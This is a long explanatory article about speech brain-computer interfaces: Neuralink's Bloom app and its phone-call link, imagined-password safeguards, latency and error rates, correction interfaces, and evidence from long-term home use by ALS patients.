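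No one has demonstrated a voice that reveals someone's secrets in full sentences. Fragments are possible, especially when a person silently rehearses exact words, such as a phone number or a song lyric. The most realistic embarrassment is probably a reply that the user composes in his head and then decides not to give, because he has silently said it clearly, word by word, much as he would if he wanted the phone to speak.

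Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. For one, which suits people who use attempted speech, they trained a decoder on attempted sentences labelled with their phonemes and on imagined sentences labelled as silence. In tests on recorded data, this training effectively stopped the decoder from producing output during imagined speech, without making it worse at decoding attempted speech. The team has not yet shown that the safeguard works live.

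Detection probably works because trying to speak also shifts the average level of neural activity, whatever the word. The researchers called this shift the "motor-intent" dimension. It was about as large as the differences between words, or larger, and was present even in the man who could move only his eyes. A detector can use it to tell trying to speak from imagining it, even when an observer would see no difference.

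The other safeguard, for people who use imagined speech, is an imagined password. The system suppressed all output unless the user first imagined saying "chittychittybangbang", which the researchers chose because it is complex and people rarely say it. One woman with ALS tested it live on 40 sentences, each with and without the password. The system correctly produced or suppressed output in 79 of the 80 trials.

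With so few trials, the true rate could be as low as about 93%. The test also favored the system because the password came up half the time and the researchers had built that rate into the language model. In daily life, a user would have thousands of other thoughts for each time he wanted to unlock his voice. He also had to say the password in his head before every sentence, which is a little like having to press the old button.

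The right safeguard for Shock depends on whether he still only imagines his sentences, as he did in the last stage of his training. If he does, engineers can't label imagined speech as silence, because the system would then ignore the sentences he wants spoken. The detector would have to distinguish words he imagines for others from words he imagines for himself, which is harder than distinguishing attempted speech from imagined speech.

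A user might be able to help by imagining the words he wants spoken more loudly than his private thoughts, so that the threshold could separate the two. In *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026), eight people in a brain scanner imagined syllables softly or loudly, and the louder ones went with more activity in areas that control speech. This is speculative, since a scanner measures blood flow rather than spikes and nobody has tried the idea with Shock's implant. The live signal display from the home visit would be a convenient way to try it.

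### "Hey Neuralink"

The Grok prototype from the home visit uses an imagined password for a different purpose. After "Hey Neuralink", the software sends the decoded request to the agent instead of speaking it. In the demonstration that 凤凰网 described, Grok took over the screen and opened YouTube. Küstür says that Neuralink presented the prototype as an early example of what better brain-computer communication might allow, and that nothing in the announcement shows it can reliably do every kind of computer task.

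Someone who moves a cursor with a BCI may need dozens of small movements and clicks to finish a task, and has to watch each one. An agent carries out all of those steps from one decoded sentence and needs no extra electrodes, but it also acts on sentences the user never meant to send.

When the voice says a wrong word, the listener can frown or ask what the user meant, and the user can take it back. An agent acting on a mistaken command may send a message, delete a file or buy something before the user notices. To stop it, the user may have to give another command through the decoder that made the mistake. By the threshold formula, if a false trigger is 99 times as bad as having to repeat a command, the software should act only when the estimated probability that the user meant to give a command is at least 99%.

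The software can also miss the trigger "Hey Neuralink" but decode the rest, in which case it may read the command aloud to whoever is in the room or on the phone. Even when the software detects the trigger, the decoder can get words in the command wrong. A capable agent can often work out what the user meant, but not if the decoder drops the word "don't" from the command.

A sensible remedy is to let the agent do harmless tasks immediately but ask for confirmation before doing anything hard to undo. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a false trigger leads to a risky request once every ten days, and that the decoder wrongly detects a "yes" to one in 50 of the agent's questions. If the errors are independent, an unwanted action gets through about once every 500 days. Confirmation adds a few seconds to each risky task. The published accounts of the prototype don't mention such a step,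 though there is little need for one when the task is opening YouTube.

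## Putting the generated voice into an iPhone call

Bloom turns Shock's sentence into sound inside his phone. Küstür reported that Bloom passes this sound directly into the call's microphone stream, which normally carries what the microphone picks up. Another way is to play the sound from a loudspeaker and let the phone's microphone pick it up, as people have long done with talking tablets.

凤凰网 wrote that the call link was not the most technically difficult prototype of the visit. That is easy to believe, because Apple had already built most of what such a link needs.

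### Loudspeaker or direct link

If a tablet plays the sentence aloud next to a phone in speaker mode, the phone's microphone also picks up reflections of the voice from the walls and other noise in the room, which for a person with ALS may include a ventilator. The sound from a small loudspeaker drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, while the background noise stays roughly the same. A voice that is 15 decibels louder than the noise at 25 centimetres is therefore only about 3 decibels louder at a metre, and many listeners would struggle to follow it.

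Playing the voice from the phone's own loudspeaker causes a different problem. During a speakerphone call, the other person's voice comes out of the loudspeaker and goes back into the microphone. Without a correction, she would hear herself a moment later. Phones prevent this with echo cancellation, which estimates how the loudspeaker's output will sound at the microphone and subtracts it:

sound sent to the listener = microphone signal − estimated echo from the loudspeaker

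The phone can also treat a synthetic voice from the same loudspeaker as echo and remove some of the speech the user wants to send. Unity's *AVAudioSessionModeVoiceChat*, a page for app developers, says that an iPhone must be in voice-chat mode for its built-in echo cancellation to work. Any estimate of how badly this would damage a synthetic voice is a guess based on how cancellation works, and the damage probably varies between phones and apps. Using a separate tablet avoids the problem, because the phone has no copy of the tablet's output to subtract, but brings back the room noise.

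The direct link avoids both problems because the voice never travels through the air. It enters the call at a steady volume wherever the phone is. The phone network still compresses the voice, and older connections cut off everything above about 3,400 hertz, including much of the hiss that distinguishes S from F. A name like "Fallon" could be clear when it leaves the phone but sound like "Salon" to the listener.

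Küstür described clear, consistent sound as Neuralink's aim, while Гоменюк reported it as a result. The company has published no listening test that would show whether it has achieved this. The direct link should sound better than a loudspeaker in almost any room, but it can't correct a wrong word.

### Apple's rules for adding speech to a call

Apple has let apps add speech to calls since iOS 18.2, which came out in December 2024. Apple's *Adding synthesized speech to calls* explains the feature to developers of apps for people who need help to communicate. The feature works in the Phone app, FaceTime and most internet calling apps, if they use Apple's processing for microphone sound.

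The user has to give permission twice. He first turns on a switch in the iPhone's accessibility settings that lets apps add audio to calls. Each app must then ask for its own permission and give a reason. If he refuses, the app can't use the feature until he changes his answer in the settings. Someone who can't use his hands may need help with these steps, but normally only once.

After that, the iPhone notifies the app whenever a call begins or ends. If the app has switched the feature on, its speech plays on the user's phone and goes into the microphone stream at the same time.

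Bloom probably uses this feature, though no published account states whether it does. Küstür's description of the link closely matches Apple's description of the feature, and ordinary iPhone apps have no other obvious way to put sound into a phone call. If 凤凰网 is right that the engineers got the link working in a morning, a ready-made feature would also explain how. The main alternative is an adapter that the phone treats as a headset, with the synthetic voice in place of the headset's microphone. This would also work, but it would add another device to charge and connect.

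If Bloom uses Apple's feature, the microphone stays on while the synthetic voice speaks. Shock's wife would then have heard the room as well as the voice, including any noise the engineers made. The microphone would also pick up any sounds a user makes while attempting to speak, so the listener might hear a slurred word and then, some seconds later, the clear version.

Muting the microphone doesn't solve this because, according to Apple, mute silences all audio, including the app's. A user who mutes the call to hide the noise of a ventilator also mutes his generated voice, and he may not notice, because his own phone could well keep playing it. An app for people who can't speak should probably show a large warning when the call is muted.

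### Other ways to phone without a voice

Before Bloom, people could already make phone calls without speaking. Live Speech, part of the iPhone since iOS 17, reads typed text aloud in phone and FaceTime calls. Apple instructs users to click the side button three times, type the text and tap Send. They can also save phrases and play one with a tap. The voice can be one of dozens that come with the phone or a Personal Voice, which Apple offers so that people at risk of losing their speech can create a voice that sounds like them.

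Relay services put a human operator between the two callers. In the United States, anyone can reach one by dialling 711. The operator reads the user's typed words aloud and types out the other person's replies. In another version, called Speech-to-Speech, an operator trained to understand impaired speech listens to the user and repeats each sentence clearly. That might have suited Shock in early 2026, if he could still speak, though with badly impaired speech, as his training suggests. Relay calls are free, but the operator hears everything, and some businesses hang up because they think the call is a scam.

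The table compares these methods for a fifteen-word reply. It assumes ten words a minute for eye-gaze typing and Neuralink's published rate of 75 for the speech BCI.

| Method | Time to produce the reply, before any reading aloud | Main drawback on a call |
|---|---|---|
| Saved phrase in Live Speech | A second or two | Limited to phrases saved in advance |
| Live Speech with eye-gaze typing | 90 seconds | Very long silences |
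| Text relay with eye-gaze typing | 90 seconds | Slow, and an operator hears the call |
| Speech-to-Speech relay | As long as the user takes to say it | Requires some remaining speech |
| Speech BCI | 12 seconds | Requires brain surgery |

The BCI's advantage is almost entirely speed, since Live Speech could already put a synthetic voice into a call. Bloom's new keyboard dictates into any iPhone app, according to Antipov, so Shock could presumably have dictated a sentence into Live Speech and tapped Send. The call link saves him from doing this for every reply, which helps a lot. But tapping Send also gives a user the chance to read the sentence before anyone hears it, and nobody has said whether Bloom waits for approval during a call.

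Dialling and hanging up are separate problems from putting the voice into the call. 凤凰网 ran the story under a heading about dialling by thought, but the text describes Shock picking up the phone and calling his wife. He may have used his hand. Many people with advanced ALS can't do that and would need another way to control the screen.

Apple announced support for BCIs as input devices in May 2025, which could help with this part. Fitt Insider (2025) described brain signals as a new kind of input alongside touch, voice and motion, and called the system BCI HID, where HID means "human interface device", the category that includes keyboards and mice. The aim is for a phone to accept a BCI much as it accepts a Bluetooth keyboard, without special software for each brand.

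The first use is for people with motor impairments. iClarified's *Apple Working on Brain-Controlled iPhone With Synchron [Report]*, which covers Apple's work with Synchron, a Neuralink rival, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that 150,000 people in the United States with severe impairments of the arms and hands could benefit. A BCI of this kind lets users choose a contact and press the call button, but it doesn't give them a voice. Someone who can't speak or move their hands needs both functions, and one implant could in principle provide them if its electrodes pick up suitable signals for each.

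### Why silence is worse on the phone

When Shock talks to someone across a table, the other person can see that he is composing a reply. She can watch his eyes and, if the screen faces her, read the words as they are decoded. On the phone she has only the sound, so she can't tell whether a silence means that he is thinking, that the decoder missed his attempt to speak, that he has muted himself, or that the line has gone dead.

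In conversation, the usual gap between one speaker stopping and the next starting is about a fifth of a second, and it varies little between languages. Preparing even a single word takes roughly six-tenths of a second, so listeners have to start planning their answer while the other person is still talking. They also read meaning into delays. If a friend asked for a lift to the airport says "yes" after a second of silence, the answer sounds reluctant.

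Telephone engineers therefore try to keep delays short. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that sets telephone standards, recommends a delay of no more than 150 milliseconds in each direction for most calls, and 400 milliseconds as the upper limit when planning a network. The caller experiences the delay twice, once as her question travels to the other person and again as the answer travels back. At 150 milliseconds each way, a normal gap of 0.2 seconds before the answer becomes half a second.

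These limits cover only the network. A speech BCI adds its own delay, which is currently far larger. Sergey Stavisky of UC Davis, quoted in Neurotech Reports, likened decoding brain activity into text to text messaging, and his team's instant voice synthesis to a voice call. By that comparison, Shock was sending his wife text messages that his phone read aloud.

The live microphone may help a little here, because a listener who hears a chair creak or a dog bark knows the line is still open. But noise suppression, which many phones apply to calls, may remove those sounds. FaceTime, where Apple's feature also works, would help more because the other person can see that the user is concentrating. ALS can also weaken the face, so a listener who doesn't know the user may misread his expression, but she will at least see that he hasn't hung up.

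### A fifteen-word reply

At 75 words a minute, each word takes 0.8 seconds and fifteen words take 12 seconds. How long the listener waits depends mostly on when the voice starts. Suppose that the voice itself speaks at 150 words a minute, or 0.4 seconds a word, and leave out computing time and the phone line for now:

| When the voice speaks | Silence before the first word | Longest silence after that | End of the reply |
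|---|---|---|---|
| After the whole sentence | 12.0 s | None | 18.0 s |
| After every five words | 4.0 s | 2.0 s | 14.0 s |
| After every word | 0.8 s | 0.4 s | 12.4 s |

Speaking after every word cuts the opening silence from 12 seconds to less than one, and the reply ends 5.6 seconds sooner. But it sounds odd, because the voice says each word in 0.4 seconds and then waits another 0.4 for the next. The software could stretch the words to fill the gaps, which would sound like slow, careful speech. It could also wait 6.4 seconds and then speak the whole sentence at normal speed without running out of words, finishing at 12.4 seconds. To choose the right wait, though, it would need the sentence's length in advance.

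If the system speaks too early, the listener may hear "goat" before the decoder has the next two words it needs to correct it to "coat". Groups of about five words seem like a sensible compromise for a text-first system. Four seconds is still a long wait, but it lets the decoder use most of the phrase to choose each word, and people often pause between phrases anyway.

A real call adds a few more delays. If the voice waits for the whole sentence, the silence the listener hears is roughly:

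silence = reaction time + 2 × line delay + 60 × (words ÷ words per minute) + wait at the end

The last term is the time the speech detector takes to detect that the user has finished. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a line delay of 0.15 seconds and the UCSF detector's half-second wait, the fifteen-word reply begins after 13 seconds, a four-word reply after 4.2 seconds and a "yes" after 1.8 seconds. If the voice starts after the first word, the silence lasts about 1.3 seconds regardless of sentence length, because the software no longer waits for the end of the sentence.

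A user with a sentence-by-sentence system can therefore make a call much easier by answering briefly and adding detail afterwards. "Yes. The blue one. It's in the hall cupboard" keeps the listener on the line better than one long sentence, although it may take slightly longer overall. Someone who likes telling long stories will find this frustrating.

Long silences can also make a reply seem to answer the wrong question. Suppose Shock's wife asks, "Shall I pick up some fish?" After six seconds without an answer, she adds, "Or are you too tired to eat?" Then the voice says "Yes, please", which was meant as an answer to the first question. Two people who know each other will sort this out, but a receptionist may write down the wrong thing.

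The app could fill some of the silence by sending a short "hmm" down the line when the neural voice activity detector indicates that the user has begun to speak, so the listener knows an answer is coming. It would have to do this sparingly, because every false start would also produce an "hmm". None of the accounts of the visit mentions such a sound.

Neuralink has not published the call's latency or a success rate for calls. The nearest figure for latency is the "few seconds" that TweakTown gave for Shock's speech in the spring, before the call link existed. The company also has not said how many calls Shock has made, how long they lasted or how often the other person had to ask him to repeat something. He and his wife held a conversation, so the delay was short enough for two people who wanted to talk to each other, but they might have tolerated even 13-second silences.

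### Telling the other person

Küstür thought Bloom's optional greeting could help someone who has never heard such a system understand the call. Its wording isn't public, but something like this would work: "Hi, this is Ken. I use a communication device, so please give me a few seconds to reply."

The request for time is the most useful part of the greeting because it explains the silence to the listener before it begins. A person who knows that a reply takes ten seconds will usually wait. The greeting's eighteen words also take about seven seconds to play, and at 75 words a minute the user could compose his next nine words in that time, if Bloom can decode while the greeting plays.

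Timing the greeting may be harder than writing it. Apple says in its instructions that the phone notifies the app when a call begins, but doesn't specify whether that means when the user dials or when the other person answers. If the greeting starts too soon, nobody hears it. If it starts too late, the call resembles a sales call, where a person answers and hears a second or two of silence before a smooth recorded voice, and many people hang up at that point. A short "Hello?" followed by the explanation would probably keep more of them on the line.

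There are good reasons to keep the greeting optional. Shock's wife doesn't need it, and a user may not want to begin every call by telling a stranger about his disability, or may prefer to explain it in his own words. A setting for each contact would make sense, with the greeting off for family and on for unknown numbers.

### Strangers, menus, banks and emergencies

Even patient strangers are harder to talk to than family, partly because they tend to ask for names, addresses and numbers, which a language model can't easily guess. At Neuralink's published error rate of 5.8%, if errors fall at random, a ten-digit phone number would come out correct 55% of the time and a sixteen-digit card number 38% of the time. Bloom could improve this by limiting the decoder to digits when the user is giving a number, or by letting him save important numbers and play them with one command.

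An automated menu that takes spoken answers may allow callers around five seconds before it repeats the question or hangs up. One or two words, such as "prescriptions", should fit in that time, but a full sentence won't if the voice waits until the sentence is complete. If the synthetic voice starts while the question is repeating, it may cause speech recognition errors. Menus that take key presses avoid the delay from decoding speech, but the user needs a way to press keys on the screen.

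Some banks identify customers by comparing the caller's voice with a stored recording. A good copy of Shock's old voice might fail this check because the software detects synthetic speech, which would lock out an honest customer. If it passed, anyone else with a good copy of his voice could pass too. A bank would do better to identify such a customer by a code in its app. But where staff insist on hearing from the account holder himself, a helper can't simply speak for him, so having a voice in the call makes him more independent.

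Delay and error matter most in emergency calls. The call handler needs an address quickly and may mistake a long silence for an accidental call. Apple's list of supported apps includes Phone but not emergency numbers specifically, so a user can't assume the added voice will work on those calls without checking with the emergency service or the phone company. Dialling the number just to test it is a bad idea. Many parts of the United States, but not all, accept text messages to 911.

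An experimental BCI should not be anyone's only way to call for help. It can miss an attempt to speak, and a person who is choking or frightened may produce brain signals unlike those in the training data. Playing a saved message with the user's name, address and condition is faster than decoding a new sentence, and a relative can set one up in a few minutes. A user who can still work a switch or an eye tracker can play the message even when the implant has stopped working.

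## Correcting mistakes, writing messages and speaking in public

The other phone prototypes from the visit help Shock write messages and talk to people in the same room. According to WATTBA's *Man met ALS belt met zijn vrouw via hersenimplantaat van Neuralink* (2026), the engineers worked at the dining table of Shock and his wife, Cheryl, and tried more than thirty versions of the software in three days, changing it in response to the couple's feedback. Neuralink estimated that this saved two to three weeks of ordinary development. Working this way also fitted the software closely to one couple's habits, and other users may want something different.

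### Starting from the lock screen

To join a conversation, a user may have to wake his phone, unlock it, find the app and open it before he can speak. Face recognition can unlock an iPhone without hands, but the other steps normally take taps or swipes. Bloom's lock-screen control removes most of these steps. According to 凤凰网, it uses Live Activities, an iPhone feature that lets an app keep a small panel on the lock screen showing, for example, a football score or a taxi's position. The panel shows Shock whether his implant is connected, and he can speak without unlocking the phone.

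A user who gets no response can check the connection status to see whether the detector missed his attempt or the implant lost its link to the phone. Without it, he may repeat a sentence several times while the app receives nothing.

凤凰网 wrote that once the screen lights up, a thought is enough to start the voice. That would mean the neural voice activity detection keeps running while the phone is locked. Some iPhones can show the lock screen all the time, but on others somebody has to wake the screen before the user can see the panel. Apple normally ends a Live Activity after eight hours, so Bloom would have to start a new one partway through the day.

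Letting a locked phone speak is probably a small security risk, since nobody but Shock can produce the brain signals his decoder needs. Privacy is a bigger worry, because anyone nearby could read his unfinished sentences if the panel showed them.

### A keyboard for other apps

The new keyboard inserts decoded words at the text cursor. Shock can write a note, answer a message or post on a social network without first writing the text in Bloom and copying it over. To use Apple's dictation or on-screen keyboard, a person must be able to speak recognisably or type with a finger.

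"Any app" probably has exceptions. Apple doesn't let keyboards from other developers type into password or phone number fields, and an app's maker can block such keyboards. If Neuralink's keyboard follows these rules, Shock needs another way to log in to his bank.

Written messages also contain question marks, line breaks and other things people don't say aloud. Dictation software usually guesses the punctuation and accepts commands like "new line" for the rest. A speech BCI could do the same, but it would have to distinguish the command "new line" from the same words used as part of a message. Neuralink has not said how its keyboard handles this.

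### Replacing a wrong word

When the decoder gets a word wrong, the keyboard shows a few likely replacements above the keys, and choosing one puts it into the text. The engineers went through several designs for this during the visit, according to 凤凰网.

The right word will often be in the row of candidates, because the decoder has already evaluated it. A user who meant "goat" and got "coat" would very probably find "goat" there. The row helps less with a surname that isn't in the decoder's vocabulary, and if the decoder leaves out a word, the user has nothing to replace.

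The software can mark words for which two candidates scored about the same. A wrong word that scored well above the alternatives gets no mark, so the user has to find it himself. 凤凰网 also wrote that the candidates appear as soon as recognition goes wrong, but software that could detect which word was wrong could usually have avoided the mistake.

It is unclear how Shock selects a replacement. 凤凰网 says he does it by thought but doesn't describe a mechanism, and WATTBA says only that he can correct errors faster. Until the visit, he pressed a button to start the decoder, so he may tap the word. Many people who need a speech BCI couldn't tap a word. Casey Harrell, for example, lost the use of a mouse and keyboard before he lost his speech, as he and the researcher Nick Card recount in *Behind the Paper*.

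For someone like Harrell, the keyboard could number the candidates and let him choose the second by saying "two" through the decoder. His early results with a small vocabulary suggest this should work well if the software accepts only a handful of commands at that moment. He could also use the implant to move a cursor.

Quick corrections matter at least as much as quick decoding. At Neuralink's published speed and error rate, and leaving out the time spent reading the text through, the average time per word is:

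time per word = 0.8 seconds + 0.058 × time per correction

If a correction takes 20 seconds, the user writes about 31 words a minute. Cutting the correction time to five seconds raises the rate to 55. Doubling the decoder's speed without faster corrections would raise the rate only to 38, so the engineers were probably right to spend part of a short visit on a row of suggestions.

### What an error rate means for a sentence

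If every word has the same chance *e* of being wrong, whatever happens to the words around it, then a sentence of *n* words has no errors with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This table compares the 5.8% that 凤凰网 reported for one participant's first week with 1%, roughly the rate of Harrell's system in controlled tests:

| Words | Free of errors at 5.8% | Free of errors at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 95% |
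| 10 | 55% | 90% |
| 20 | 30% | 82% |
| 40 | 9% | 67% |

At the higher rate, a 40-word message nearly always needs a correction. At 1%, two out of three can go out as they are.

Real errors aren't independent, however. A wrong word changes the context the language model uses to predict the next one, so one mistake can cause another. If the decoder puts the boundary between two words in the wrong place, both come out wrong. A cough or a late start by the detector can spoil half a sentence, and some sentences are hard because they are full of names.

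In an invented example, nine sentences in ten are easy, with a word error rate of 2%, and the tenth is hard, with a rate of 40%. The average is still 5.8%, but about 74% of ten-word sentences are free of errors, compared with 55% if errors were spread evenly. For twenty-word sentences, the figures are 60% and 30%. The user gets more clean sentences, but the bad ones are worse. A listener can usually guess one wrong word in ten, but the user has to repeat a sentence with four wrong words.

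Many errors also do little harm. "I'll be at home by six" means the same without the "at". At an error rate of 5.8%, about 75% of ten-word sentences would keep their meaning if half of all errors were harmless and errors occurred independently. More harmful errors include lost negatives, wrong names and wrong numbers. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, warned that mistakes in key meanings still affect everyday use and safety.

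江流川 also asked whether Neuralink had set the test sentences in advance and how accurate the system would be in free conversation. Sentences set in advance are easy to score because the researchers know what the participant meant to say. They also let the participant operate the decoder without having to think of something to say.

Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink, has also moved beyond set sentences. It announced on 14 September 2026 that the first person with its implant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had chosen her own words, answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren in a live phone call. Her grandchildren, like Shock's wife, were friendly listeners. Neuralink announced Shock's call more than six weeks later.

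### Check first, or speak and repair

A user can read each sentence before the voice says it, or let the voice speak immediately and correct mistakes aloud. He can also store phrases that must be spoken without errors.

For a text message, checking the words before sending them is best. The recipient isn't waiting in silence, and a written mistake stays on her screen, where the user can't clarify it with tone of voice or notice her puzzled look and correct it. The keyboard suits this because the words stay in the message box until the user sends them.

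On a call, checking every reply is probably too slow. Suppose that reading and approving a ten-word reply adds four seconds, while repairing a harmful mistake aloud takes eight. If half of errors are harmless, about a quarter of replies need a repair, so speaking without checking adds an average of two seconds per reply. Most replies also have no delay. Details like an address or a time are still worth checking, even on a relaxed call.

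Correcting a mistake by speaking again takes some skill. A user whose "goat" came out as "coat" may well get "coat" again if he repeats the sentence, because the language model still rates "coat" as more likely. He would do better to say "the animal". To notice the mistake, he also has to listen to his synthetic voice while planning what to say next.

Neuralink's system may already have had an approval step in September. The News International reported that the participant who told his partner "I love you" started the system, thought the phrase and then confirmed it. He may have been approving the decoded words or only signalling that he had finished.

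Medical conversations need more care. At Neuralink's published rates, four minutes of talking would contain around 17 errors. One of them could turn "I can't take penicillin" into "I can take penicillin", and the listener might not notice because both sentences make sense. Allergies, current medicines and wishes about treatment rarely change from day to day, so the user can store phrases about them in advance and have a relative check them. The phrases need updating when details such as a dose change, because an outdated phrase will sound as clear as a correct one.

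Stored phrases can't describe a new pain, so the user should compose an answer, check it on the screen and ask the doctor to repeat it back. The extra seconds this takes matter less face to face than on the phone. The user should also approve the sentence himself, even when a relative thinks she knows what he means. In slides for the German Ethics Council, Willett (2025) wrote that developers must take care to ensure the user's agency, and called this a solvable engineering problem.

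### Ordering a coffee

During the visit, the engineers took Shock and his phone to a noisy café, according to 凤凰网, the only source that describes the trip. There he ordered a coffee through Bloom, for the first time without someone else relaying his words. The report doesn't say how many attempts he needed or how long the order took.

A speech BCI is harder to use in a café than at a dining table. The implant records nerve cells, so a coffee grinder doesn't drown out the user's words as it would at a microphone, but the barista still has to hear the phone's loudspeaker over the grinder. The direct link that Neuralink built for calls doesn't help in a face-to-face conversation. Other people's conversations could also set off the speech detector. The UCSF detector made no false starts while its users listened to podcasts, but in a café several people talk at once, and some of them may be talking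 to the user.

The barista presumably didn't know Shock as his wife does, but she expected him to order a drink, so she could probably have understood "latte" even if it came out as "ladder". She could also see him, and could read the words if he turned the phone round. The worst likely result of a misunderstanding was the wrong coffee. A stranger at a pharmacy would have more possible requests to consider and more reason to worry about guessing wrong.

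Saying "A small latte, please" takes 3.2 seconds at 75 words a minute, and a customer with the implant can prepare the sentence while he queues if the app lets him hold it. The barista's questions are harder to handle because he can't prepare all the answers. She may ask about milk, whether he is staying and what name to write on the cup. If he feels the queue growing behind him, he may also rush his attempts to speak, which could make them harder to decode.

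The trip also tested whether the system could work outside the house. 凤凰网 wrote that Neuralink's aim with Bloom was to fit the whole speech decoding system into a phone. It is not clear whether the phone did all the decoding at the café or an engineer had brought a laptop.

### Bradford Smith outdoors

Bradford Smith, the earlier Neuralink participant with ALS, can't speak or move his limbs. His wife recalled that he couldn't communicate outside on a sunny day, but with an implant he was already talking outdoors, though by a different method. Wexler reported in *1st ALS patient to get Neuralink brain implant finds new voice* that he moves a cursor with his brain signals, types on a screen and has the computer speak in a copy of his old voice.

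Before the operation, Smith typed with an eye-gaze system, which kept him in dark rooms. He has since used the implant at one of his children's football matches and to give a talk to young people at his church. He was also thinking about travelling beyond his city for the first time in five years.

Typing speed matters much less for Smith's church talk than for Shock's coffee order, because a speaker can type a talk days ahead, correct every word and play it when the time comes. Conversation at a football match leaves much less time for typing and corrections. To keep up, Smith uses AI that suggests replies. "It is not perfect, but it keeps me in the conversation", he said. A suggested reply saves a lot of typing, but the user may pick one that is only close to what he wanted to say.

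Typing with a cursor lets Smith check his words before anyone hears them. He picks the letters or the suggestion himself, and a slip usually produces a visible typing error, whereas a speech decoder can produce a wrong word that is spelled correctly and makes sense in the sentence. A cursor is slow, but it could be better for a careful message to a doctor. Shock's method should be much faster in conversation, which is presumably what Willett meant when he said the field had progressed from "point-and-click to speech".

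Shock's speech implant may eventually let him move a cursor too, which would give him a way to pick replacement words without using his hands. According to WATTBA, the implant records from the area that controls the speech muscles. Smith was able to steer a cursor by thinking about his tongue and jaw, after thinking about moving his arms and hands didn't work well.

Smith's cursor also drifts as his brain activity changes, and he has a tool for adjusting it himself. He can see the drift because the pointer moves when he wants it to stay still. A person using a speech BCI has no pointer to watch and may notice a change in their brain signals only when the voice gets more words wrong.

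## What long-term home use has shown

A few weeks before Neuralink described its visit, זרחין (2026) argued in *השבב של מאסק החזיר לחולה ALS את הקול* that the real test of a speech implant lasts years and that a video can't settle it. Casey Harrell, who uses the UC Davis system, has come closest to passing that test. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) described his first 22 months with the implant in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, published in *Nature Medicine* on 15 June. UC Davis Health (2026) credits Brown University and the Mass General Brigham Neuroscience Institute as partners in the work.

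In those 22 months Harrell ran the system for 3,801 hours, nearly all of them without a researcher in the house. He produced 183,060 sentences, totaling 1,960,163 words.

### Hours and words

Harrell takes part in BrainGate2, a long-running trial of brain implants for people with paralysis. For the first 280 days after surgery, he could use the system only when a research assistant came to set it up and oversee it, and on those days he averaged 3.7 hours. The trial's rules then changed to let his carers connect the equipment. Over the next 397 days, he used it on 364 and averaged 9.5 hours on those days. That is about 61 hours a week, a little less than the 70 he estimated when he spoke to Scientific American in 2024.

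The paper's abstract describes all 3,800 hours as use without researchers, but the daily averages suggest that about 300 of them came from the earlier, supervised period. That still leaves roughly 3,500 hours of unsupervised use.

Harrell spent about 15% of those hours talking, since two million words at his average of 56 words a minute would take about 583 hours. The rest of the time, he used his computer, corrected text, listened to other people or left the system idle. He produced about 4,400 words per day of use, while people with unimpaired speech typically say more than 10,000 a day. But his earlier methods were far slower, at 6.8 words a minute through an assistant who had learned to understand him and 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse.

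### Where the 99% comes from

The UC Davis researchers measured the 99% accuracy themselves in Harrell's home. In periodic tests, they showed him 50 to 200 sentences on a screen, he tried to say each one, and they compared the decoder's output with the original sentences.

Harrell's accuracy passed 99% when he used his voice, at an average of 30.6 words a minute. When he mouthed the words silently, he reached 49.7 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5%. He found silent speech less tiring and gradually switched to it in daily life, which raised his everyday speed from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. News reports such as Constantin's give 99% accuracy and 56 words a minute together, although Harrell reached that accuracy at a much slower speed.

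In conversation only Harrell knew what he had meant to say, so he rated each sentence himself:

| Harrell's rating | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct at once | 53.3% |
| Correct after he fixed it | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | 7.7% |

The paper's headline figure, 92% "at least mostly correct", is the sum of the first three rows. Harrell withheld the top rating even if "cat" came out as "cats", but he gave "mostly correct" when about two-thirds of the words were right. One sentence with that rating read "very decision because you will see so many jokes". His wife might work out what he meant, but a pharmacist probably couldn't. About 14,000 sentences were incorrect, or roughly 32 per day of use.

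Harrell's sentences averaged 10.7 words, and 53.3% of them were right at once. If errors fell at random, that would imply a word error rate of about 5.7%. Real errors cluster, so his rate at home was probably higher. Neuralink's 5.8% looks similar, but if its participant was copying sentences from a screen, Harrell's experience suggests they would do noticeably worse in conversation.

Accuracy also varied with tiredness, speaking speed and topic. Long sentences scored lower, partly because Harrell often ran several together and a single wrong word ruled out the top rating. His longest fully correct sentence had 215 words. In later months, he produced longer sentences and got more of them right.

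### Why the signals drift

Jennifer Collinger, a neural engineer at the University of Pittsburgh, told Scientific American that the signals an implant records can change within minutes to hours. The brain moves slightly with every heartbeat and breath, which can bring one cell into an electrode's range and take another out. Over months, scar tissue can form around the electrodes and weaken the signal. The user may also tire or find an easier way to form words.

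Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cell near one electrode fires 20 times a second when Harrell tries to say K and 10 times when he tries to say G. A decoder using only this electrode could choose K above 15 spikes a second and G below 15. Overnight, a second cell comes into range and adds 10 spikes a second whatever he tries to say. The electrode now records 30 for K and 20 for G, both above 15, so the decoder always chooses K, even though Harrell is speaking as he did the day before.

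The first remedy is to measure each signal against its own recent average:

adjusted signal = (signal now − recent average) ÷ recent spread

If he says K and G equally often, the average was 15 yesterday and is 25 today. On both days, K is 5 above the average and G is 5 below it, so the decoder can tell them apart again. Harrell's software calculates the average and spread from his last 5 to 20 attempts to speak.

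This doesn't help if the first cell drifts out of range and the electrode stops responding to K. The decoder then has to rely more on other electrodes, so some of the numbers inside the network must change. Harrell's decoder has a small set of numbers for each day, which correct that day's signals before the rest of the network uses them. The software creates a new set once he has produced five or six sentences.

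### How the decoder learned from conversation

Harrell's ratings also let the decoder keep training while he talked. When he marks a sentence as correct, the software can match his brain activity to the words. A request to turn on the air conditioning can become a training example, so he doesn't have to stop talking to read sentences from a screen. He rated nearly 98,000 sentences correct right away.

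A decoder that trains on its own output could easily get worse, for instance by adapting too closely to one morning's topic. To guard against this, Card and colleagues' software mixed the new sentences with examples from three earlier days. It also set aside about a third of the new sentences as a test and kept an update only if the new version did better on them. Harrell said he pressed the wrong rating button on fewer than 1% of sentences, though the researchers couldn't check this.

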